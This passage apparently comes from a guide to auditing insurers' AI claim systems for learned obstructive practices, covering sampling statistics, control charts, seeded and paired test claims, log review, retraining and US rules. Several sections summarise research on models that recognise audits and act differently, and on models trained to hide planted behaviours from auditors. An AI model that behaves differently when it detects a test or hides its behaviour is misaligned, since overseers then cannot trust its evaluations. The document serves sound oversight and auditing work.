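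A dispute over roof claims in Oklahoma shows how a harmful practice could enter the baseline. Thousands of homeowners there say that State Farm ran a programme to reduce payouts for wind and hail damage. The Nation's *State Farm Is Embroiled in a Scandal* reports, based on unsealed court documents, that the programme began in Texas in June 2020 and reached other states within six months. State Farm has defended its tactics as ordinary business operations. If the homeowners are right, a system trained and tested on Oklahoma roof claims from 2021 onward could match the adjusters' decisions perfectly and still underpay nearly everyone. Claims from before the programme, adjusted for repair costs, would make a better baseline. The Nation also reports that roofers quickly noticed that State Farm had stopped paying in full for replacements. Contractors see claims from many insurers, so a supervisor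 could ask them whether payments still cover the work.

### What appeals can and cannot prove

Appeals come with a second decision already attached, which makes the overturn rate tempting as a measure of error. Suppose claimants appeal 800 of Example Mutual's 8,000 denials and win 640 of the appeals. The overturn rate is 80%. If every appeal reached the right answer, 640 denials were wrong and 160 were right, but nobody has checked the other 7,200. If all of those were right, the wrongful share is

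640 / 8,000 = 8%

and if all of them were wrong, it is

(640 + 7,200) / 8,000 = 98%

The appeals therefore establish a minimum for the total but little else about it. The same weakness affects the "90% error rate" alleged in the nH Predict lawsuit and repeated in Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026).

Real figures leave the share of wrong denials just as uncertain. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses data that insurers reported to the federal government. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials at least in part. That is about 9% of all denials, but because most denials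 were never appealed, the share that should not have stood could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. KFF notes that insurers may have issued some of the overturned denials simply because the requests lacked documents at first.

People who appeal differ from people who don't, which can bias overturn rates in either direction. Those with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but those who are very ill or can't understand the denial letter may drop a strong case. This selection may also vary by service. In KFF's 2022 figures for traditional Medicare, claimants appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals, but they appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and supplies and won 63.9%. The services differ in other ways too, so the contrast doesn't prove that the low appeal rate caused the high success rate. Still, a change in the mix of services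 could move an insurer's overturn rate even if its decisions got no better or worse.

Companies are also hard to compare. Appeal rates ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 19.9% at CVS Health, and overturn rates from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Denial rates depend heavily on which services need the insurer's approval. UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance Health only 4.2%, but Elevance received about 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth about 1.0, which works out to roughly 13 denials per 100 members at both companies. KFF could not break the numbers down by type of service because the government did not collect that detail. A federal pilot is collecting it in 2026.

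A falling overturn rate can be a bad sign, because the appeals staff may have become stricter or the insurer may have learned which claimants lose on appeal. Mello and colleagues warn that a tool for predicting successful appeals may base its predictions on the insurer's own past behaviour, and so give the insurer a reason to keep denying claims. Supervisors learn more from reading the reversals and sorting them by reason, office and kind of claim than from the rate alone. If forty reversals all concern the same clause, for example, supervisors could start by examining how the insurer applies it.

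### Deciding unappealed denials again

Independent re-adjudication supplies the missing evidence. Example Mutual draws 400 denials at random from the 7,200 that nobody appealed. Reviewers from outside the unit decide them again, with some paid claims mixed in, and find that 60 of the 400 denials were wrong, which is 15%. Applied to all 7,200, that gives an estimated 1,080 wrongful denials:

(640 + 1,080) / 8,000 = 21.5%

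The standard error of the 15% is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400), or about 1.8 percentage points. Unappealed claims make up nine-tenths of all denials, so the 95% margin for the overall figure is 0.9 × 1.96 × 1.8, or just over 3 points on each side. The wrongful share is probably between 18% and 25%, a much narrower range than 8% to 98%. Getting it takes about 133 hours of reading at 20 minutes a file. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 900 files.

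The interval covers only the luck of the draw, not the reviewers' mistakes. Let t be the true share of wrongful denials, s the share of those that reviewers recognise and f the share of correct denials that they wrongly condemn. The share they report is then ts + (1 − t)f, so

t = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

If reviewers recognise 80% of wrongful denials and judge 5% of correct ones to be wrongful, then t = 0.10 / 0.75, or 13.3%, and the overall estimate falls to 20%. If they share the department's habits, recognise only half of wrongful denials and never misjudge a correct one, t is 30% and the overall estimate is 35%, well outside the interval. If two reviewers separately decide some of the same files, their decisions will show how often they disagree, but not how often both are wrong. Seeded test claims can provide estimates of s and f.

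The reviewers also need a clear question, because a denial can be right on the papers in the file and still be wrong if the insurer never asked the plumber or the doctor for a missing document. Reviewers who work only from the file will approve that denial. For a smaller sample, perhaps 50 claims, someone should call the claimants and collect the evidence a fair investigation would have found.

The same method works for accepted offers and long delays, and it can help with disputes that single files can't resolve. In May 2026, California's insurance department began an action that could suspend State Farm's licence over its handling of claims from the January 2025 wildfires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge denies move to dismiss State Farm collusion lawsuit* (2026). The company acknowledges that it mishandled some claims but denies a "general practice" of doing so. Independent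 people could decide a random sample of the files again to estimate how many it mishandled. The regulator and the courts would still have to decide how many amount to a general practice.

### Huskey v. State Farm

People outside an insurer can look for patterns by asking its customers, since they can't sample its files. The plaintiffs in *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in Illinois in December 2022, did this. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners, allege that State Farm uses algorithms to separate simple claims from those that look complicated or fraudulent, and that Black homeowners' claims are more likely to be handled slowly and with suspicion.

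Huskey and Wynn's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) relies on a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states. NPR Illinois (2022) credits the survey and analysis to a New York University law school centre that also represents the plaintiffs.

| Experience reported | White respondents | Black respondents | Probability of a chance result, according to the complaint |
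|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer asked for extra paperwork | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
| Claim paid within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
| Three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

The paperwork gap is about four standard errors by the two-group formula, assuming everyone in the sample answered. The evidence on interactions is weaker than the complaint suggests, because chance could produce the result nearly 10% of the time, and most researchers would not call that significant. The complaint's categories, "one-to-three" and "three or more", also overlap, so claims with exactly three interactions are counted in both.

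State Farm (2023) asked the court to dismiss the case. It called the lines drawn by the survey "patently arbitrary" and said there was no indication that the survey controlled for anything except race. It added that the plaintiffs had not said what the algorithms were, how they were biased or whether they had affected either woman's claim. The point about controls is serious because, if Black respondents had older roofs, larger losses or more storm damage, those differences could explain part or all of the gap.

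Wynn's own claim comes closer to a controlled comparison. A storm tore the roof covering off her townhouse and the ones attached to it, and she and a white neighbour also insured by State Farm filed claims on the same day for similar damage. Wynn alleges that State Farm took about three months longer to handle her claim, required more documents and inspections, and paid her less. But two claims can differ for many reasons, including which adjuster handled each one.

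The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) let part of the case proceed under the Fair Housing Act and dismissed the rest. At this stage the plaintiffs needed to allege only a "plausible" disparity, not an "airtight" one, and the judge noted that their complaint did not indicate whether the survey controlled for other factors. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. Carrier Management (2019) reported that in an earlier suit about damaged property in Chicago, the same court refused to consider statistics on State Farm's treatment of policyholders in mainly African-American neighbourhoods.

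The case has moved slowly since then. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a magistrate judge wrote in February 2024 that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged sorting tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools first and postponed class-wide claims data to a second phase. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused to compel it to produce more evidence. In February 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and class certification was pending.

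The case therefore documents no learned obstructive pattern. It is useful to a supervisor for its choice of measures, which are paperwork, delay and the number of contacts. Even this survey probably missed the people who gave up. The complaint says it is reasonable to assume that some did, but gives no number.

The plaintiffs also describe a feedback loop that an insurer can check for. If 2% of claims are fraudulent in each of two groups of 1,000 claimants, an insurer that investigates 20% of one group and 10% of the other will find about four frauds in the first and two in the second. A model trained on those results would treat the first group as twice as risky. Dividing the frauds found by the claims investigated, instead of by all claims, gives the correct rate of 2% for both groups, provided the insurer chose which claims to investigate at random within each group.

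Surveys of customers also attract people with grievances. Los Angeles County's *Complaint for Restitution, Civil Penalties, and Injunctive Relief* cites one in which 82% of the State Farm customers who answered open-ended questions after the wildfires reported negative experiences. Angry customers may have been the most willing to write an answer. The *Huskey* survey is less affected because it compares two groups, and angry customers' greater willingness to respond would distort the comparison only if it differed between the groups.

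### Control charts and alarm thresholds

A supervisor who looks at ten signals every month needs a rule for when to act. A control chart plots a signal over time around a centre line, with limits that mark how far chance alone would usually move it. For a rate p measured on n claims, the conventional upper limit is

p + 3√[p(1 − p) / n]

If independent handlers send a second request in 6% of water claims and the system handles 400 such claims a month, the chart's upper limit is 9.6%. The centre line should come from the independent rate. If it comes from the system's own first year, the chart can only detect change, and a practice that was there from the start will never cross the limit. Recalculating the line every quarter from recent months also hides a slow rise, because the limit rises too.

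The more signals a supervisor watches, the more often one will move by chance. If each of ten unrelated signals has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tracking the ten signals separately in 20 groups, defined by kind of claim and office, means 200 checks a month and 2,400 a year. The table gives approximate results for three thresholds. The last column shows the chance that a true rise in second requests from 6% to 9%, in a group with 400 claims, sets off the alarm in any one month.

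| Threshold | False alarms a year | Upper limit | Chance of catching the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 standard errors | 120 | 8.3% | 67% |
| 3 standard errors | 6 or 7 | 9.6% | 33% |
| 3.66 standard errors | Fewer than 1 | 10.3% | 17% |

The strictest threshold comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests (here, 5% divided by 200). For the three comparisons in *Huskey*, the same correction would set the threshold for each at about 1.7%. Based on the complaint's figures, the paperwork gap clearly meets that threshold, but the gap in interactions has not been shown to meet it.

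No threshold in the table is right for every purpose. At three standard errors, the alarm has about a 70% chance of catching the rise within three months, which is tolerable for a request that delays claimants by a week but too slow for denials of urgent treatment. One workable arrangement is to have someone read ten files when a signal crosses 1.96 standard errors and to start a formal investigation when it crosses 3. A supervisor can also give more weight to related signals that move together, such as second requests and abandoned claims in the same office. But a single storm can move five signals at once, so agreement between them isn't proof of obstruction.

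The supervisor needs a different chart to detect small, lasting changes, because a rise from 6% to 7.5% would cross the three-standard-error limit in only about one month in twenty. A cumulative sum chart adds up the excess from month to month. Among 400 claims, the supervisor expects 24 second requests at a rate of 6% and 30 at 7.5%. Each month, the supervisor adds the number of requests above 27, the midpoint, or subtracts any shortfall, never letting the total drop below zero. At 30 requests a month, the total grows by three, so an alarm set at 18 would sound after about six months.

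All these limits assume that claims are independent, but two hundred claims from the same hailstorm share a cause, a contractor shortage and perhaps an adjuster. Month-to-month variation will then be wider than the formula predicts, so false alarms will be more common. Supervisors can check by comparing the predicted variation with what they see in quiet months, and widen the limits if necessary.

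Certain events should also trigger a closer look, whatever the charts show. Insurance Thought Leadership suggests increasing scrutiny after a material change to the model or its data, a spike in overrides, or the launch of a new product. It also says an insurer that reduces its reviews because a system has performed well should be able to show evidence for that decision.

### After an alarm

Someone outside the claims department must be responsible for each alarm, with a deadline and the authority to stop the practice. If second requests in water claims reach 10%, for example, that person should start with the quickest checks: whether someone changed a code, whether the database counted some requests twice, and whether a storm or a new product changed the mix of claims. These checks take a day or two and will explain many alarms.

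If they don't explain this rise, the owner should list what changed shortly before it, including the model version, the playbook, the document library, the targets and the people on the team. Meanwhile, independent readers should examine about 50 of the affected files. In the worked comparison, a third of the system's requests were surplus, so at that rate about 17 of the 50 files would contain a needless request. The readers also need the payment data, or they are likely to miss most of these requests.

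While the insurer waits for the answer, it can protect claimants by having a person approve each second request in water claims and by stopping the automatic closure of files when a reply is pending. This takes some staff time, and the insurer may pay a few claims it should have questioned further. For denials of medical care, the safer interim step may instead be to send every doubtful case to a doctor who has not seen the recommendation.

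Investigators should record what they found even when the cause was innocent. If the alarm on water claims has gone off four times in a year and someone recorded a storm as the cause each time, the next supervisor can check the weather records.

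## Testing the system directly and correcting it

A supervisor who has seen document requests rise can test the system directly by giving it claims whose right answer is already known. Anyone who can submit a claim can run the simplest tests. Other tests require access to the system's logs, its training data or the model itself. When the software comes from a vendor, the logs are usually the easiest of these to get and the model the hardest.

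### Seeded test claims

A seeded claim that tests for obstruction should be complete when it arrives. Suppose Example Mutual invents 100 burst pipe claims, each with clear photographs, a plumber's invoice and a proof of loss. Two outside adjusters agree beforehand that nothing is missing and on what the policy owes. A reviewer can then be sure that any further document request is needless, which is hard to know with a real file. The test team answers the system's letters as a homeowner would and records how long payment takes. On some claims it doesn't answer, to see whether the system sends a reminder or lets the file close.

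If the system sends no needless requests in a test of 100 invented claims, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a system with that rate would have a nearly 5% chance of sending none (0.97¹⁰⁰). The insurer also has to keep the invented claims out of the payment run, the fraud databases and the figures it reports.

The same claims can test reviewers if the team attaches a wrong recommendation to each. Suppose reviewers see 40 such claims and correct 20. The catch rate is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 0.079, so the 95% interval is

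0.50 ± 1.96 × 0.079, or roughly 35% to 65%

The reviewers may therefore miss anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds of such faults. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 percentage points takes about 385 claims, which an insurer could collect by adding 32 a month for a year. If eight reviewers split the original 40 claims, each would see only five, which is far too few to grade individual reviewers.

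*InsClaimBench* (2026) tests language models on 3,780 invented motor, property and health claims with known answers. Six general-purpose models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Four claims experts, who judged about a tenth of the claims, averaged 97% on the decision whether to pay.

A model could also pay the correct amount despite an error in an earlier step. The researchers looked at pairs of claims for which a model paid the right amount both times, but at least one intermediate finding, such as the cause of the loss, should have differed between the two claims. Depending on the model, 27% to 68% of these pairs contained an error in such a finding. Testers should therefore check the reasons for a payment as well as the amount. The test files were tidier than real claim files, and the benchmark doesn't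 measure document requests or delay.

### Paired claims

In a paired test, the tester submits the same claim twice, changing one fact that does not affect what the insurer owes. For example, one version might mention that the claimant has a lawyer. If adjusters used to make more demands on people without lawyers, a system trained on their files may do the same.

Suppose a tester submits 300 pairs and records which versions get a second document request. In 258 pairs, the system treats both versions alike. In 30, only the claimant without a lawyer gets the request, and in 12, only the claimant with a lawyer does. If having a lawyer made no difference, the 42 unequal pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The gap, measured in standard errors, is

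(30 − 12) / √(30 + 12) = 18 / 6.48 ≈ 2.8

Chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one test in a hundred. The net effect is 18 extra requests in 300 claims, or 6%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 10%.

Some of the unequal pairs may be noise, because many language-model systems give different answers to the same file on different runs. Noise should fall about equally on both sides, so it makes a real gap harder to see but doesn't create one. Submitting some pairs of identical files shows how much noise there is. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) compared versions of each patient's case under the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. It also tested 24 configurations, including the same model with reasoning switched on and off. An insurer should test the configuration it uses.

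The 300 pairs should come from many different claims. If the tester makes them from only 30 claims, one odd claim can account for ten of the differences, and the formula will overstate the evidence.

A system that sends everyone the same needless request will pass a paired test. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that kept its original answer in nearly 96% of cases after the researchers added demographic or social details. This consistency is reassuring about bias, but it doesn't show that the answers were right.

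A useful companion test is to change a fact that should matter, such as whether a pipe burst or had leaked for months. Even when the models in *InsClaimBench* had judged the first version correctly, they got 29% to 40% of the required changes to their main findings wrong.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system may behave differently when its input looks like a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. When they showed a model the same application under four names that suggested different races, it always ranked all four versions equally. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also ranked applications equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the equal rankings don't prove that the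 models were hiding a preference.

The researchers then disguised the comparison by mixing applications of different quality. Only 2% of the models' own descriptions now mentioned a fairness test, and no demographic difference remained significant after correction for 36 comparisons. List order had an effect at least comparable to any demographic difference they measured. They also planted gaps of known size to check their method. It measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

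An insurer can copy both precautions. It can submit two versions of a claim weeks apart through the normal channels, under different names and with ordinary policy numbers. Before relying on a result that shows no problem, the tester can add needless requests to a known share of the recorded results and check whether the analysis detects them. The tester can also compare how the system treats test claims and similar real ones, since a large difference would suggest that something identifies the test claims as tests.

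Asking the system to explain its decisions is no substitute for testing it directly. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports an audit in which seven models slightly favoured doctors whose names suggested they were women or from minorities. This preference never appeared in the models' explanations.

### Reading an agent's logs

An agent's log should contain every document it opened, every message it drafted or sent, every reply and every change of status, with the time of each. Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators that a company should be able to reconstruct an agent's actions from its logs, according to the NAIC minutes.

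The sequence of events can expose a fault that no single letter shows. Suppose a homeowner's photographs arrive at 10:02, and the agent asks for better ones at 10:03 without opening the files. The letter is polite and looks reasonable, but the agent had no basis for judging the photographs inadequate. Thirty days later it closes the claim, although the homeowner's reply is in another inbox.

People can read a few hundred such logs, at perhaps 15 minutes each. A second AI model can read every log, but it will raise many false alarms if obstruction is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 logs contain an obstructive step, and the second model flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It produces 800 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, so about one flag in seven is right. People should check the flags and read a random sample of unflagged logs to find out what the model misses.

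False alarms can be much more common than that. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor looked for hidden traits in models without being told what to expect. With one way of questioning, it correctly concluded only 8% of the time that an unmodified model had no hidden trait. In the other cases, it usually reported a vague goal of keeping users engaged. Other ways of questioning raised its accuracy on the unmodified model to about half.

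The second model may also accept needless requests as normal practice if it learned from the same adjusters' letters as the first. Using a model from another developer reduces this risk, as does giving the second model a written definition of a needless request and requiring it to cite the log entry behind each judgement. A model from another developer may still have learned the same industry customs, so its catch rate needs testing on logs seeded with needless requests.

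### Retraining without one office's files

Developers who have the training data can test where a practice came from. In the invented comparison of two offices, the system made second document requests in 14% of water claims, which was close to the north office's rate, so that office's files were the suspected source.

The developers train three versions of the system. The first learns from all the files, the second from all but the north office's files, and the third from all but an equal number chosen at random. They then run the same test claims through each version. If the rates of the harmful practice are 14%, 7% and 14%, the north office's files are the likely source. Without the third version, they couldn't tell whether the rate fell because of which files they removed or because they removed so many. They should also train each version several times, since two training runs on the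 same data can produce different models.

If all three versions sent the request in 14% of claims, that wouldn't rule out the north office as a source of the habit. Other offices may have had the same habit, and the system could still learn it from their files. The developers could then remove the suspect practice from every office's files at once. They also have to balance the kinds of claim, because dropping an office near the coast may remove most of the storm claims.

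*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports the closest published experiment. It studied OLMo 2, an open language model that its developers had trained on 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. The model refused harmful requests, but it had unintentionally learned to comply sometimes if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by how closely they matched this behaviour inside the model, changed the data and trained the model again.

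| Change to the training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs at random | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 2.9% |
| Swap the preferred answer in those 30,000 pairs | 1.7% |
| Remove all pairs from four suspect sources | 1.2% |

The sources were 20 other language models that had written the answers, so the method in the last row is the closest to leaving out an office. That method reduced the fault by 85% without lowering the model's score on a mathematics test. The experiment covered one model family and one kind of fault, and many of the responsible pairs were plainly wrong when someone looked at them.

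Tracing is easiest when the bad examples stand out. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary ones and identified the harmful ones with nearly 100% precision. An adjuster's needless request for an invoice looks like thousands of proper requests, so an insurer shouldn't expect similar results.

### Looking inside the model

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers use interpretability methods to try to work out from these what the model has learned. With a simple statistical model, developers may only need to read the weight it gives each fact about a claim, but a language model has billions of internal settings, none with an obvious label.

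In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. The result suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to tell whether access or skill made the difference. The successful teams also used several methods, so the exercise doesn't show that examining the internals was essential.

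Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test with an AI investigator in place of human teams. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or made-up citations, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit it. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internal workings.

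Tools that examined a model's internals helped with only some models. Among models that were easier to investigate, the tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents describing the behaviour, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% for those trained on examples of it. The tools made the investigator slightly less successful on models trained more strongly not to confess. Claim systems learn from examples, which is the harder case, but insurers have presumably not trained them to deny harmful practices.

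Training data may be more useful than further questioning. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI auditor that rated how likely it was that someone had fine-tuned a model for harm. When the auditor could only question the models, it rated a harmful model above a harmless one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had the training data instead, it did so 85% of the time. With all its tools, it caught 56.2% of harmful models at a false alarm rate of 1%. However, these were deliberate attacks, and a harmful practice learned from claims staff may look quite different.

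Newer methods may do better. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models it tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed the planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it. A system that sends a needless request in 14% of water claims would have been excluded.

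Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, can help flag training data before it does harm. Researchers record a model's activations when it shows a trait, such as flattery, and when it doesn't. The difference gives a direction for that trait, and researchers can score each training example by how strongly its activations match it. Xiao and Aranguri note that these scores correlated strongly with how models changed after training. An insurer could try to build a direction for evasiveness from pairs of evasive and helpful letters. Scoring letters this way might catch a vague demand for "any further documentation", but would probably miss a clear and courteous request for an invoice the insurer doesn't need, because nothing in the wording is wrong.

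Results on specially prepared models may not carry over to real ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in medical models, such as lower doses for Asian patients. They found that how researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily auditing tools recover it, even when the models show the behaviour equally often.

None of these experiments was run on an insurer's own claim system. No one appears to have published a case of retraining such a system without a suspect office's files, screening adjusters' letters with persona vectors, or having several teams audit a system blind. An insurer that tries these methods should first plant a known habit, such as a needless invoice request, in a test copy and check whether the methods detect it.

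### When the vendor refuses access

Vendors may refuse to share training data or model internals because these are trade secrets or contain other insurers' files. Imsirovic said that the rights to test a system and to be notified of important updates can be much harder to obtain than other controls, because they depend on the contract. An insurer has the most leverage to negotiate these rights before it signs the contract.

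If the vendor won't share its data, it may agree to retrain the system while an outside auditor chooses which files to omit and checks the results. The insurer then has to trust that the vendor retrained the same version it sells. If the vendor refuses this too, the insurer can submit seeded and paired claims and read whatever logs it holds. These tests can show that the system obstructs claimants, which is reason enough to restrict it, but they can't show where it learned to do so.

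### Stopping or restricting the system

Once tests confirm a harmful practice, the insurer has to protect new claimants while it looks for the cause. Switching the whole system off is the surest way, but staff then have to do its work. If they need an extra 30 minutes for each of Example Mutual's 100,000 claims, a year without the system takes 50,000 extra hours, or about 33 people working 1,500 hours each. Switching it off only for the 10,000 water claims takes three or four people. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared planning for a shutdown with planning for the sudden loss of a key employee.

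A narrower restriction may be enough. The insurer can let the system pay claims but not request documents, or let it draft letters but not send them. If the system is an agent, staff must also cancel any actions it has already scheduled, such as a reminder due next week or an automatic closure on day 30.

 

Going back to an earlier version helps if the practice began with an update. If the system learned it from staff in its first training, every earlier version will have it too. Imsirovic pointed out that a modern system may include prompts, retrieved documents, memory, tools and permissions as well as the model. The insurer has to restore all of these together and run the seeded claims again before relying on the result.

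### Relabelling, retraining and retesting

To correct the training data, the insurer can have claims decided again independently and replace the staff's decisions with the results. Suppose Example Mutual trained its system on 50,000 closed claims. Deciding them all again at 20 minutes each would take nearly 16,700 hours. The 3,000 water claims with a second document request would take 1,000 hours, and 600 others chosen at random would add 200. The random claims are worth including because they may contain practices that nobody suspected.

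Relabelling pairs can work better or worse than deleting them. When Xiao and Aranguri changed 30,000 pairs, swapping the labels reduced the fault more than deleting the pairs did, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 72.5% to 68.2%. When they changed only 3,000, deletion worked better. Developers should try both and compare the results.

Cleaning is less dependable if a model wrote some of the training text, because traits can pass through apparently unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference for an animal passed through faithful paraphrases, even when the text contradicted that preference, though the evidence is limited to pairs of the same model. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to find and remove the responsible examples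 in three models, with inconsistent success. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that can identify and prevent the transfer, but its experiments concerned animal preferences, not claims habits. If an older claim system wrote the letters, it is safer to test that system for the harmful practice and leave out its text if the test finds it.

Developers should keep several hundred of the newly decided claims out of training and use them for the retest. Suppose the old version sends a second request in 42 of 300 such claims and the new version in 18. Only the old version sends it in 28 claims, and only the new version sends it in four. By the formula for paired claims, the improvement is (28 − 4) / √32, or about 4.2 standard errors. Someone should still read the four requests that only the new version sends, and check that the system hasn't started to pay claims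 it should question.

The insurer also needs to repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the model. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* says its fixed audit design can test a new model in a day. Reusing the same test claims makes versions easy to compare, but a vendor that knows the claims can tune its system to pass, so some of them should be new each time.

### Reopening affected claims

Retraining the system won't compensate claimants who have already given up. Staff at Example Mutual should start with the 50 who never got their money after the needless photograph request. They can reopen each claim without waiting to be asked, decide it using the photographs already on file, and phone the claimant, who may ignore another letter. At an average of $4,000 each, paying these claims would cost $200,000. Some of the other 950 claimants may have accepted a low offer to end the wait, so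 staff should also check a sample of their payments.

People should make these decisions, because the corrected system has only just passed its tests. The search should also cover every version that had the practice, not just the one running when the alarm went off. Logs make the search quick, but without them staff may have to look through old letters for the wording of the request.

If the system learned the practice from staff, the practice also harmed people whose claims never went through the system. The north office may have sent the same needless request for years before the system arrived, and those claims need reopening too. The office also has to stop sending the request, or the next version of the system will learn it from the new files.

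## Meeting US rules on automated adverse decisions

An insurer that finds an obstructive practice in its claim system has to ask which rules the practice broke and whether following them would have revealed it sooner. Five kinds of US law are relevant. Some require a person to approve individual decisions, some call for the insurer to monitor results across claims, and a few do both.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Approval of single decisions | Monitoring across claims |
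|---|---|---|---|
| State unfair-claims laws | Insurers of every kind | Not required | Not required, but regulators look for repeated violations |
| NAIC Model Bulletin | Insurers in about half the states | Not required | Expected, in proportion to the risk |
| State laws on AI in health coverage | Health insurers and the firms that review care for them | Usually required for denials of care | Required in some states |
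| Federal Medicare rules | Medicare Advantage plans, and contractors in a pilot for traditional Medicare | Required for denials of care | Plans publish yearly totals |
| Bad-faith law | Insurers whose policyholders can sue them | Not required | Not required, but a lawsuit may uncover a pattern |

Many American workers fall outside most of these rules. Large employers often pay for their workers' health care directly and hire an insurer only to run the plan. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, generally exempts these self-funded plans from state insurance laws, and it blocks most bad-faith suits over employer health coverage. Under ERISA's claims regulation, the person who decides an appeal may not defer to the first decision, and may not be the person who made it or that person's subordinate. But a plan can follow this rule in each appeal without ever counting its denials.

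### Unfair-claims laws

The NAIC's model act on unfair claims practices covers delay, duplicate demands for proof and low offers as well as denials, so it addresses more kinds of obstruction than the newer AI laws. It also applies to software. Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* summarises a March 2026 issue brief in which the NAIC took the position that state insurance law applies equally whether a person, an algorithm or a vendor makes the decision.

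State regulations can be more specific. California's regulations forbid an insurer to persist in seeking information not reasonably required to resolve a claim dispute, which comes close to describing a needless request for photographs. They also give the insurer 40 days after proof of claim to accept or deny the claim, and if it needs longer, it must explain why in writing every 30 days. Software can meet that requirement with a form letter, so a supervisor who checks only whether the letters went out on time would learn which claims are slow, but not whether the insurer had a reason to keep them open.

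Regulators enforce these laws partly through market conduct examinations, in which examiners sample an insurer's files. The NAIC's Market Regulation Handbook uses a benchmark error rate of 7% for claims, above which examiners presume a general business practice. Whether a learned obstructive pattern exceeds that rate depends on how they draw the sample. At Example Mutual, the needless photograph request affects 1,000 claims, which is 1% of all 100,000 claims, well under the benchmark, but 10% of the 10,000 water claims, which is over it. The examiners also have to recognise the request as needless. If they recognise one in twenty, they will record an error rate of 0.5% even in the water claims.

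An insurer can prepare for this by calculating its own error rates for each kind of claim and having independent reviewers judge the files. The law doesn't require it to do so.

### The Model Bulletin

The NAIC adopted its Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers in December 2023. A bulletin tells insurers how a regulator interprets existing law, so it creates no new statute and takes effect only in states that issue it. Mondaq reported that about 24 states had adopted it by spring 2026, and its *AI Regulation In Insurance* still put the number at roughly half the states that October.

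Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written program for governing its AI systems. The program should set out who is responsible, how the insurer tests its systems for errors, bias and drift (a decline in performance as conditions change), and how it oversees vendors. Regulators may ask to see the documents during an examination. The bulletin doesn't require a person to approve each decision.

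Following the bulletin could expose an obstructive practice that a system learned from staff, but only if the insurer tests for one. An insurer that measures accuracy by comparing the system's decisions with past staff decisions can document many favourable results even while the system repeats that practice. The bulletin doesn't tell insurers to measure accuracy against independent re-adjudication instead.

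It also allows lighter controls where people are more involved in the final decision. This makes sense if those people judge the claims themselves. If they accept nearly every recommendation, their review does little, yet the insurer may monitor the system less because of it.

### The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

The bulletin is addressed to insurers. The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, is a set of optional questions that visiting examiners can ask insurers. The supplement will probably have more influence than the bulletin on what insurers write down, because companies prepare for the questions they expect.

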